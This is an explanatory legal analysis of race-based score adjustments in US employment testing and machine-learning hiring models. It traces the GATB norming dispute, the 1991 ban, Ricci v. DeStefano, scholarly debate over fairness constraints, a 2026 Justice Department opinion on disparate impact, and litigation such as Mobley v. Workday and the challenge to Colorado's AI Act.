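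The council also thought the adjustment would make the test only slightly less accurate at predicting job performance. In one of its calculations, 20% of majority applicants but only 4% of minority applicants qualified for referral on raw scores. With within-group scoring, 20% of both groups qualified, and the correlation between scores and performance fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overpredicted black workers' performance, the fall was larger, from 0.23 to 0.18. The loss of accuracy would matter most to an employer with 10 or 20 good candidates for each job.

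The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* called for continuing to adjust scores, but with better samples and more honest reporting. Employers and applicants would see both the applicant's within-group percentile and their chance of being an above-average worker. For example, a black applicant might have a 40% chance and a white applicant a 50% chance, even though both were at the 50th percentile of their groups.

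The council also suggested recommending everyone who qualified under either ranking. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks for four candidates. The raw ranking produces three white candidates and one black candidate, and the within-group ranking produces one white and three black. The employer would meet all six people on the two lists, so nobody would lose a recommendation, although the six would still be competing for two jobs.

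### Who gains from the adjustment

Gottfredson objected that the remedy did not match the problem. The test wrongly rejected low scorers of every race, but the service raised the scores of every black and Hispanic applicant and no one else. Eleven of the 71 good white carpenters failed the test, and the adjustment would not have helped them.

She also simulated an adjustment large enough to give good black carpenters the same chance of passing as good white ones. The number of good black carpenters who passed rose from 8 to 14, and the number of poor ones from 5 to 17. This is the most damaging objection to the council's argument, because the council defended the adjustment for the sake of able workers, but two-thirds of those who gained were poor workers.

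The example is extreme, however. Supervisors rated 78% of the white carpenters and 36% of the black ones as good workers, a much larger difference than a test with a validity of 0.30 would predict from the gap in scores. The black carpenters may have been that much weaker, or the supervisors may have rated them unfairly low. The council acknowledged that ratings could be biased. If these were, some of the "poor" workers who gained from the adjustment were good ones, and the adjustment was partly a correction.

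Gottfredson also argued that the council had underestimated the test's validity, for instance by not accounting for the studies covering only people who already had jobs. But even if the true validity were 0.50, the formula would still add 75% of the gap to each black applicant's score.

This dispute is harder to settle than one about biased labels, because the adjustment did not correct an error about any individual. A raw score of 283 did not understate the performance the service could expect from a black applicant. The adjustment evened out the effect of errors on the two groups by preferring some people with lower expected performance, although the expected difference was often small.

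### What Congress banned

In the summer of 1990, a government whistle-blower gave the conversion tables to the *Richmond Times-Dispatch*, a Virginia newspaper. Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced in July that she would suspend the test for two years. About 30 state agencies were using it to assess some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

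President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill that autumn because he thought it would lead employers to hire by quota. The sponsors of the next bill faced the same accusation and agreed to include a ban on adjusting scores, which became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

The ban, in section 2000e-2(l) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (2011), applies to employers, employment agencies and anyone else who selects or refers candidates for employment or promotion. They may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoff scores or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban therefore protects white people and men as well as minorities and women. It does not cover lending, university admissions, or score adjustments based on age or disability.

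Within that area, the ban is very strict. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters by a written exam and a practical one. The written exam predicts success well for white candidates and badly for others, and the practical exam does the opposite. Weighting the two exams differently by race would make the results more accurate but would still be illegal. A federal appeals court held in *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006) that a city had broken the ban by separating civil service exam scores by race and sex, and Bent concludes that even an otherwise lawful affirmative action plan is no defence. Courts have made an exception for physical tests, so an employer may require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women.

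The 1991 ban applies to race-based adjustments of employment test scores whether they are corrections or preferences. An employer with strong evidence that a test underrated black candidates, as New York's prison service had, could no longer choose to add points to their scores and would have to change the test for everyone.

### Does the ban cover classifiers?

The Act does not define "employment related tests", and Bent argues that a machine-learning model is not one. Title VII uses the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere, including in the rules on disparate impact that Congress added in the same Act, so Congress presumably chose the narrower term deliberately. The debates in Congress were about the GATB and similar tests of ability. Bent also gives the example of an employer with a valid affirmative action plan who interviews white applicants with a school grade average of at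 least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. He thinks the ban allows this because grades are not a test the employer sets, and that a model which predicts success from such records is no different.

This is plausible for a model that reads CVs. It is much weaker for software that scores applicants' answers to questions or their performance in an online game, since those are tests in the ordinary sense. Oddly, it would also allow a city that cannot weight two exams differently by race to let a model weight other information differently by race for the same reason. A court might instead consider what the model does. Like the GATB, it gives each applicant a score that is supposed to predict job performance, and the employer selects from the top.

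If a court did treat a classifier as a test, the method of mitigation would matter. Separate thresholds would be the clearest violation, because they are different cutoff scores. In the shortlist of six, setting a threshold of 0.62 for men and 0.54 for women would do what the Employment Service did with scores of 327 and 283. Adding a bonus to women's scores would adjust scores, and reject-option classification, which changes decisions near the threshold according to group, would alter results.

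Mitigation during training is harder to classify. Suppose a developer uses data on race to impose a fairness constraint, but the finished model does not receive any applicant's race. Every applicant faces the same scoring rule and cutoff. The closest parallel from the era of paper tests is a settlement in Illinois over licensing exams for insurance agents. From 1985, the test's designers had to favour questions that black and white candidates answered correctly at similar rates. They used data on race to choose the questions, but marked everyone's answers in the same way.

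An employer could argue that such a model has no earlier results to alter. The ban's wording supports this, since it refers to changing the scores or results of a test, not to designing one. A rejected applicant could reply that the developer chose the constraint to change the results by race. That argument would be stronger if the model also used each applicant's race as an input, because it could then select exactly the same people as two separate thresholds would. The employer would then be relying on the thresholds not having been written down.

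## Ricci v. DeStefano: discarding a test because of its racial results

The 1991 ban stops American employers from adjusting test scores by race, but it does not mention discarding a test. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded its firefighter promotion exams in 2004 after white candidates did much better than black and Hispanic ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was disparate treatment. The majority also said that an employer may consider race when designing a test, before anyone takes it. Lawyers disagree about what this distinction means for bias mitigation.

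### The exams

In late 2003, New Haven held exams for firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains. Under a contract with the firefighters' union, a written exam counted for 60% of the score and an oral exam for 40%. The consultants who designed the exams deliberately consulted a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about what the jobs involved, and two of the three assessors on every oral exam panel were minorities.

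| Exam | Group | Passed / took it | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 25 / 43 | 58% | |
| | Black | 6 / 19 | 32% | 0.54 |
| | Hispanic | 3 / 15 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 16 / 25 | 64% | |
| | Black | 3 / 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| | Hispanic | 3 / 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Every ratio is far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Because so few people took the captain exam, a gap as large as the one between white and minority candidates would arise by chance about one time in ten. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap on the lieutenant exam, which was nearly three standard errors.

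Passing did not guarantee a promotion, because the city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. The ten candidates eligible for the eight lieutenant posts were all white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain posts. The highest-scoring black candidates came 13th and 15th.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the test results, and others if it did not. After five public meetings, the city's civil service board split two to two, so the results did not take effect and the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the test then sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid a neighbour to record the study materials and said he had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day.

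The trial court ruled for the city. It reasoned that New Haven had treated everyone alike, since all the candidates had taken the same test and the city had discarded all their results. An appeals court agreed.

### How much evidence the city needed

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, rejected that reasoning. The city had discarded the results because the top scorers were white, and its good intentions did not change that. The city therefore needed a legal justification, and the only one it offered was that using the results might have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim.

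The firefighters argued that avoiding a disparate-impact claim could never justify disparate treatment, or could do so only if the exams were in fact unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this too strict, because Congress had prohibited both kinds of discrimination and few employers would fix a bad test if they first had to be certain that it broke the law. The city argued that an honest belief was enough. The majority thought this too lenient, because employers would discard good tests at the first sign of a disparity, which would amount to a quota system. It instead required a "strong basis in evidence" that the employer would be liable if it did not act, a standard it took from constitutional cases about racial preferences.

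New Haven did not meet this standard, because its main evidence was the racial disparity in pass rates. That disparity was enough to start a disparate-impact case, but the city would have been liable only if the exams were not related to the job or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The city's contract with its consultants provided for a technical report on the exams, but the city never asked for it.

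The city suggested three alternatives. Counting the written exam for 30% and the oral exam for 70% would have let it consider three black candidates, but it had no evidence that this weighting would identify equally good officers. Rounding scores into bands would have made four black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible, but the majority said that doing so after seeing the results would violate the 1991 ban. The third alternative was an assessment centre, where candidates act out typical tasks. The evidence for it was a few remarks by a rival consultant, and other testimony indicated the city could not have set one up in time.

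The majority also used the ban on re-scoring tests by race to support its standard. It reasoned that discarding a test for racial reasons is a larger step than re-scoring it, so an employer should need strong evidence before doing so.

### The dissent

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought New Haven had good reason to distrust its exams. The 60/40 weighting came from a two-decade-old union contract, and the city had never asked whether another method would identify better officers. The rival consultant testified that none of the at least 10,000 firefighters he had spoken to had ever claimed that the highest scorer on a written test made the best officer. Nearby Bridgeport had given its oral exam more weight, and minority firefighters held a third of its lieutenant and captain posts. In New Haven, nearly 40% of residents were black, but only one of the 21 fire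 captains was black.

Ginsburg would have required only that the employer have "good cause" to believe that the exams could not be justified as necessary for the job. An employer with good cause would not be discriminating at all, so it would need no defence. She also pointed out that the firefighters had no right to promotion and that nobody else had been promoted in their place.

The justices disagreed partly about whether the exams had measured candidates accurately. If the written exam rewarded memorising textbooks and underrated black candidates who would have led well, discarding it removed measurement bias, but if it measured everyone equally well, the city took a chance of promotion away from people who had earned it. The majority was right that New Haven had done little to find out which was true. But the majority's own defence of the 60/40 weighting was also weak, since it simply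 presumed that the city and the union had negotiated the figure for a rational reason.

### Before and after the scores

The U.S. Supreme Court expressly allowed employers to consider, before they give a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. New Haven could probably have chosen the 30/70 weighting in advance, for all candidates, if it had evidence that it would work just as well. Bent agrees that such a change would not be disparate treatment.

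A company that uses a model faces a similar choice about timing. Suppose it has scored its twenty applicants, sees four men and two women on the shortlist, and changes the list to three of each. This is the closest parallel to what New Haven did, and it arguably goes further, because the city did not give the promotions to anyone else. The company would need strong evidence that its original list was unlawful, and if its model counts as an employment test, the 1991 ban would forbid the change even with that evidence.

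Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) argues that *Ricci* has little relevance to most models because the Court was protecting firefighters who had spent months preparing for an announced test, whereas most models score people on existing records. The argument works well when a company replaces its model before the next round of hiring, but it is weaker for applicants the company has already scored. Kim writes that the injury arose from the candidates' expectations, but the majority wrote that it arose only "in part" from them. The majority started from the premise that the city had acted because of race, which would be equally true if no candidate had studied.

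Suppose the company compares two models on past applicants before using either. They predict equally well, but the first selects women at 60% of the men's rate and the second at 85%. Choosing the second resembles choosing the exam weighting in advance. Kim adds that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals, and cites experiments in which removing one person from the training data changed the decision about someone else. A man rejected by the second model can therefore hardly claim a right to be judged by the first.

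Changes to training data also come before anyone is scored, but the reasons for them vary. Kim gives the example of supervisors who consistently marked down black employees who were as productive as their colleagues. A developer has to consider race to spot those ratings, but removing them takes only an unfair advantage from white applicants. A developer who reweights or relabels the data until both groups succeed equally often may have no evidence that any record was wrong. Kim expects courts to be suspicious of methods that pursue proportional results for their own sake, and considers the law on automated adjustments during training quite uncertain. Developers have a better defence if they can give a substantive reason for each change, for example that a feature was unreliable.

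In his *Ricci* concurrence, which no other justice joined, Justice Antonin Scalia gave the best argument against relying on timing alone. He wrote that an employer that avoids a quota but deliberately designs its hiring practices to produce the same result still discriminates intentionally, "just one step up the chain". Months before the first application arrives, a company could train a model to select men and women at exactly equal rates, and it is hard to see why training it early should make that lawful.

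*Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, a 2022 paper by Jad Salem, Deven Desai and Swati Gupta, proposes a way to account for bias without giving every woman a fixed bonus. It recommends a form of banding in which an employer ranks one candidate above another only when the difference between their evaluations exceeds the uncertainty in them. In the shortlist example, suppose the company has evidence that its model underrates women by between 0 and 0.10. The third woman's score of 0.55 could then mean a true probability from 0.55 to 0.65. The fourth man's 0.60 falls inside that range, so the company cannot rank either above the other and has to look at both more closely.

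This uses the evidence more honestly than a bonus of 0.10 would. The legal risk remains, because the range extends upwards only for women. In *Ricci*, the majority quoted an appeals judge who had no doubt that banding would be forbidden if an employer adopted it "to make lower black scores seem higher". That objection concerns the employer's purpose, so choosing the bands in advance might not answer it.

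### Does a fairness constraint discriminate?

Bent imagines an employer that tells a computer to pick good employees, subject to a constraint that uses data on race. He thinks a rejected white applicant could establish a case of disparate treatment, which the employer would then have to answer. The applicant could show intent because a person chose the constraint. To show causation, the applicant could ask the court for access to the program and rerun it without the constraint. If the program then selected the applicant, that would show that race had made the difference.

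Kim disagrees with Bent's starting point because she thinks much debiasing is not discrimination. She compares it to recruitment. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer had advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool. A male employee who wanted the job faced more competition, but a federal appeals court held that this was not a harm he could sue over. Kim also rejects Bent's test of causation because there is no single "unconstrained" program to use as a comparison. Without the concern about race, the designers might have chosen different data, features or type of model.

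Her objection is strong when a team has rethought its whole model, but much weaker when a developer adds a penalty for unequal selection rates to a finished model. The earlier version is then a real program that the company can run on the same applicants. An applicant may not even need to prove that he would otherwise have got the job, because the federal employment statute requires him to show only that race was a motivating factor. The employer can still limit the remedies by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

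Kim goes furthest in defending some models that use a person's race when making a decision. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for black defendants than for white ones. A model that ignores race will then give unstable housing too much weight for black defendants. Kim argues that weighting housing differently for each group need not be disparate treatment, because the effect depends on each person's housing as well as their race.

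If the evidence is right, this corrects an error, but a white defendant with the same record could still get a different score because of his race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test of causation as changing one thing and seeing whether the outcome changes. Kim replies that for an algorithm, the comparison should be with what would have happened if its designers had not considered race. A court might accept that, but it would have to move away from a simple test the Supreme Court recently endorsed.

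### Defending the constraint

If Bent is right that a constraint requires a defence, the employer could first try to meet the standard in *Ricci*. Bent doubts that this would succeed, because a model built to predict good employees is arguably job-related by definition, and a constrained model that predicts less accurately is arguably not an equally valid alternative.

This assumes that the model's labels are sound. If the employer has evidence that supervisors underrated black employees, both the claim that the model is valid for the job and any accuracy comparison based on those ratings become much weaker. Evidence that an adjustment corrects an error is therefore also the most likely to satisfy *Ricci*. An employer that has evidence only of a disparity is in the same position as New Haven.

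Bent prefers to defend the constraint as voluntary affirmative action, which the Supreme Court has allowed in two employment cases. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), a company reserved half the places in a training programme for black workers, who held 1.83% of its skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a public employer with an affirmative action plan promoted a woman to road dispatcher over a man with a slightly higher interview score. The Court upheld both plans. Bent derives three conditions from these cases:

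- There is a "manifest imbalance" in jobs from which employers traditionally excluded the group.
- The plan does not unnecessarily harm other workers or completely bar their advancement.
- A plan that reserves a specific number of places is temporary.

An employer using this defence can admit to a preference and argue that the law permits it, without proving that the model is wrong about anyone. *Ricci* did not discuss the earlier cases, so lower courts have had to work out where each rule applies. In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), a federal appeals court held that procedures an employer sets up in advance to promote equal opportunity may count as affirmative action. It also held that an employer who throws out the results of an existing procedure because of race or sex must meet the *Ricci* standard. A constraint that the employer adds before scoring anyone would fall under the affirmative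 action rule, which is more lenient.

An employer whose workforce is already balanced would fail the first condition, even if tests showed that its new model would reject most black applicants. Bent wants courts to accept a predicted disparity as an alternative to an existing imbalance. He cites federal guidelines that allowed employers to act on the likely effects of a practice they were considering. His proposal would extend *Weber* and *Johnson*, and it would bring back much of what the *Ricci* majority feared, since a statistical disparity alone would justify using race.

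Bent also suggests that judges may tolerate constraints because, unlike separate admission standards, they do not create visible victims. That may be an accurate prediction, but it is a poor justification, because losing a job over one's race is no less harmful when the person cannot find out.

### Public bodies and the Constitution

Public employers such as New Haven must also obey the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. The majority in *Ricci* did not decide whether New Haven had violated the Clause.

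Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, whose argument Kim discusses, think that algorithmic fairness methods such as separate cutoff scores by race are at serious risk of failing this test. They find a possible justification in cases about government contracts, where the Court has allowed racial preferences to remedy a government's own past discrimination. To rely on it, a public body would have to measure how much of a present disparity its own discrimination had caused, and adjust its model by no more than that. Adding a fixed number of points to every black applicant's score to reach parity would not qualify.

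This approach ties the size of the adjustment to evidence, which few fairness methods do. Kim objects that hardly any public body could use it, because proving past discrimination requires evidence of a discriminatory purpose, and an agency that collected such evidence about itself would expose itself to lawsuits. The approach also does nothing about unintentional errors, such as poor data on a minority group. Kim would let an agency correct those without admitting wrongdoing. She distinguishes race consciousness, such as studying which groups a policy affects, from racial classification, which means making decisions about individuals based on their race, and argues that only classification triggers strict scrutiny.

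### The rulings of 2023 and 2025

Both Bent and Kim wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful because of how they used applicants' race. North Carolina, a public university, had violated the Equal Protection Clause. Harvard, which is private, had violated a part of the Civil Rights Act that covers institutions receiving federal money. The Court found that the programmes had no measurable goals or end point, relied on stereotypes and, because places were limited, used race against some applicants. A university may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if it ties that account to the applicant's character or abilities.

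The Court did not ban the collection of data on race, although Waller and colleagues' 2024 article describes the ruling as a ban. The law treats collecting such data differently from using it to make decisions about people. Kim cites an earlier case in which a federal court held that asking about race did not by itself subject the census to strict scrutiny. A university or employer can therefore still measure whether its model treats racial groups differently.

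The 2023 ruling weakens Bent's constitutional argument the most. He compared a fairness constraint to the law school admissions policy the Court upheld in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), because both treat race as one factor among many, but that comparison now offers little protection. Kim also cited *Grutter*, to show that a racial classification can survive strict scrutiny, but her main argument is that many methods do not classify anyone by race, and the ruling did not settle that question. Ho and Xiang's approach has held up best, because the Court still recognised a compelling interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination.

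The case did not concern employment, and the Court did not overturn *Weber* or *Johnson*. Bent's defence for private employers therefore survived the ruling, but it depends on those two old precedents, whose reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Court's more recent view of racial preferences.

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A lower court had ruled against her partly because, as a member of a majority group, she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII sets the same standard of proof for everyone. It sent the case back without deciding whether Ames's employer had discriminated against her.

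A white or male applicant who challenges a debiased model therefore no longer has to meet that extra requirement in the courts that used to impose it. The applicant must still prove that the employer treated them worse because of race or sex. *Ames* did not decide whether using a fairness constraint counts as such treatment, and no court had ruled on that question when Kim wrote in 2022.

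## The US Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact

The courts have not settled how far an American employer may go to reduce a racial gap in hiring, but the executive branch has taken a position. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. In February 2026, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, asked the Justice Department whether the law's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them.

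On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The Office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for the effects of a practice alone, and so pressured employers to make decisions based on race.

### The argument about pressure

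In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The Office thinks the EEOC has made the second step so demanding that a disparity is often enough to put an employer at legal risk. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so a cautious employer will check its results by race and change its decisions until any disparity looks small enough to be safe. The Office's main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighter exams. The Office reasons that because the Constitution forbids the government to order employers to discriminate by race, the government may not pressure them into it either.

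The Office therefore treats disparate impact as a tool for detecting hidden intentional discrimination. It relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* and on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that part of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that this finding was doubtful, because the company had segregated its jobs by race. That may be so, but instead of relying on such doubts, the Court held that a lack of bad intent did not excuse a procedure that kept black workers out for no good reason.

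### Three changes to the standard

The Office's first change makes business necessity much easier to prove. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts and the EEOC would presume that common selection procedures are job-related, and only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job could create liability.

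The Office's examples of such procedures include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court struck down a graduation requirement and a general intelligence test because neither was significantly related to job performance. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with a change Congress made in 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court had required workers to disprove an employer's business justification. Congress moved the burden of proof to the employer, and the Office's presumption would move much of it back to workers.

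Most screening models, even those trained on supervisors' prejudiced ratings, would pass the easier test because predicting ratings looks like a rational business purpose. A model that favoured applicants with long hair might fail it.

The second change is stricter proof of causation. From the start of a case, an applicant would have to identify a specific practice and give facts showing that this practice, rather than outside circumstances or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. This change has the best support in earlier rulings, since the Supreme Court required specific causation in *Wards Cove* and again in a 2015 housing case. But rejected applicants seldom know what a model measured or whether a recruiter overruled it. Title VII helps them somewhat by letting a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated. The Office does not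 discuss that provision.

Under the third change, the applicant would have to prove that an alternative practice reduces the disparity and serves the employer equally well, including in cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The Office also requires this proof for any liability, whereas the statute requires it only after the employer has shown business necessity. The difference is small when a practice is useless, because the employer can drop it. It matters more when the practice is of some use but not necessary.

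### Validation and affirmative action

The Office also rejects the EEOC's rules on validation. Validating a selection procedure means gathering evidence that it measures what the job needs. Under the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact usually has to validate it. The Office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance, and argues that such demands push employers to balance their results by race instead, which is cheaper.

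Validation studies require a lot of paperwork, but they are one of the best ways to learn whether a model underrates a group. An employer that stops validating its model will have less evidence that any later adjustment corrects an error.

The Office objects even more strongly to the EEOC's affirmative action rules, which let employers act on a predicted disparity without first establishing a violation of Title VII. Bent's defence of fairness constraints relied partly on these rules. In the Office's view, employers may use race at most to remedy specific instances of past discrimination. The Office sets out the case that *Weber* and *Johnson*, the two rulings that allowed voluntary affirmative action, are no longer law, but it does not say that they are no longer law.

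### Kim and Johnson's reply

Pauline Kim, who wrote *Race-Aware Algorithms*, and Olatunde Johnson answered the Office in November 2026 with *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*. Legal Theory Blog posted the abstract in *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

Kim and Johnson first object that the Office misdescribes the standard of proof. The Office calls the EEOC's approach a qualified "racial-proportionality mandate", but they answer that Title VII does not require proportional selection. The three steps of a case support them. An employer whose model selects black applicants at half the rate of white applicants can lawfully keep it if the scores predict performance well enough to satisfy a court and nobody can offer an equally good alternative with a smaller gap. Under another part of Title VII, which the Office itself quotes,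 the law does not require preferences to cure a statistical imbalance.

Kim and Johnson also argue that the Office misconstrues the statute's text and purpose. Congress expressly wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and its aim was to make employers remove arbitrary and unjustified barriers, regardless of motive. If disparate impact only served to detect intentional discrimination, it would add little to the ban on disparate treatment. They see no conflict with the Equal Protection Clause, and they argue that Congress had authority to enact the law under its powers to regulate commerce and to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. The National Women's Law Center (2026) similarly accuses the Office of ignoring over fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991.

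Kim and Johnson are less convincing when they say that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The Office offers little evidence, and "forces" is too strong a word for most employers, but the doctrine does put pressure on them. Fear of disparate-impact claims influenced both New Haven and the Employment Service, although neither case shows how often this happens. Congress banned race-adjusted test scores in the same Act that confirmed disparate-impact liability, so it evidently thought that employers could obey both rules.

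### What the opinion binds

The opinion binds the EEOC, which asked for it, but it is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, and judges may continue to read Title VII as before. The 1978 guidelines also remain in the federal regulations. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* advises employers to be cautious about abandoning validation, because validation evidence is still useful in court.

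The opinion may still influence private cases, since employers can borrow its arguments. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect challenges that use these arguments. A supportive post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) calls the constitutional question "primed for resolution" by a Supreme Court very different from the one that decided *Ricci*.

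### An employer's three options

Suppose an employer has 500 white and 500 black applicants and 300 interview places. Its model selects 200 of the white applicants (40%) and 100 of the black applicants (20%), so the ratio of the black selection rate to the white rate is 0.5. A second, equally accurate model would select 162 white and 138 black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The employer could also keep the first model and adjust its scores by race until it selected the same number from each group as the second.

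| Option | White / black interviews | Claim by a rejected black applicant | Claim by a rejected white applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 200 / 100 | Serious, unless the model is well validated | Weak |
| Switch to the second model | 162 / 138 | Weak | Uncertain, and depends on the reason for switching |
| Adjust scores by race | 162 / 138 | Weak | Strong |

If the employer keeps the first model, the EEOC is now unlikely to object, but a rejected black applicant can still sue. The ratio is far below four-fifths, so a court applying the established standard would probably expect the employer to prove that the model is related to the job. The second model makes the employer's position worse, because refusing to use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap is a ground for liability under the statute once somebody has shown that it is available. Under the Office's standard,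 however, that claim would fail if the second model cost more or its accuracy were open to reasonable dispute.

The third step of a disparate-impact case encourages the employer to switch to the second model, but the Office casts doubt on doing so. It argues that even a racially neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because members of one group are "balanced down". White applicants would get 38 fewer interviews under the second model, and an email showing that the employer chose it to alter the racial balance could become evidence against the employer.

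The Office's position is contradictory. It treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity as a sign of intentional discrimination. But by the Office's own account, an employer that adopts the alternative because the disparity is smaller is intentionally discriminating against white applicants. The Office does not explain how an employer can avoid both accusations.

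The Office's legal support for the second accusation is also weak when applied to private employers. It cites a passage in *Callais* about decisions by government bodies, and Justice Samuel Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case. It does not discuss what the majority in *Ricci* wrote about designing a fair test in advance.

Adjusting the scores by race would give each group as many interviews as the second model would, but it carries the greatest legal risk. Even if the 1991 ban does not cover the model, the employer would need a defence to a disparate treatment claim, and the opinion makes the EEOC less likely to accept one based on affirmative action.

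Switching models therefore looks safest for an employer worried about lawsuits from either side, provided that the employer switches before scoring any applicants and can give a reason other than the racial totals. One such reason would be evidence that the first model penalised a kind of work history that was unrelated to performance.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private suit over screening software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for northern California. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools had a disparate impact on applicants by race, age and disability. Workday sells software to employers and did not itself reject him, but in July 2024 the court let him argue that the company was liable as the employers' "agent", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants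 aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined.

Mobley and the other plaintiffs have asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

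Much of the dispute is about causation, the subject of the Office's second change. Workday argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses whether to enable the disputed features and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

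That last comparison is weaker than it looks because most job applications end in rejection or silence. Software could considerably lower an applicant's chances without changing the typical reply. A better test would compare how often similar applicants reached the interview stage with the features on and off.

The Office's opinion cannot decide the case, and it expressly leaves aside disparate impact by age, since age does not attract strict scrutiny under the Constitution. The race and sex claims are more vulnerable if the court adopts the Office's reasoning. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes, but the plaintiffs are now less likely to get its help.

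### Colorado's exemption for diversity

The federal government has used the same constitutional argument against Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional disparate impact. It exempted systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

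The AI company xAI challenged the law in April 2026, before it took effect. It claimed, among other things, that the exemption wrote racial classifications into law without a compelling justification, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the duty to prevent disparate impact compelled companies to discriminate and that the exemption authorised them to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

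The exemption's wording was narrower than the Justice Department's (2026) announcement suggested, which described it as covering "discriminatory algorithms" designed to advance diversity. Expanding a pool of applicants most naturally means finding more people to apply, for example by advertising a job more widely. The exemption would not obviously have covered a company that set a lower threshold for shortlisting women. The reference to customers is harder to interpret, because a bank might say that it was expanding its pool of customers when it approved more loans to one group.

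A magistrate judge suspended enforcement three days after the department joined the case, while xAI was still preparing its request for an injunction, LawFuel reports. On 14 May, Colorado replaced the Act with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on telling people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the repeal may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.
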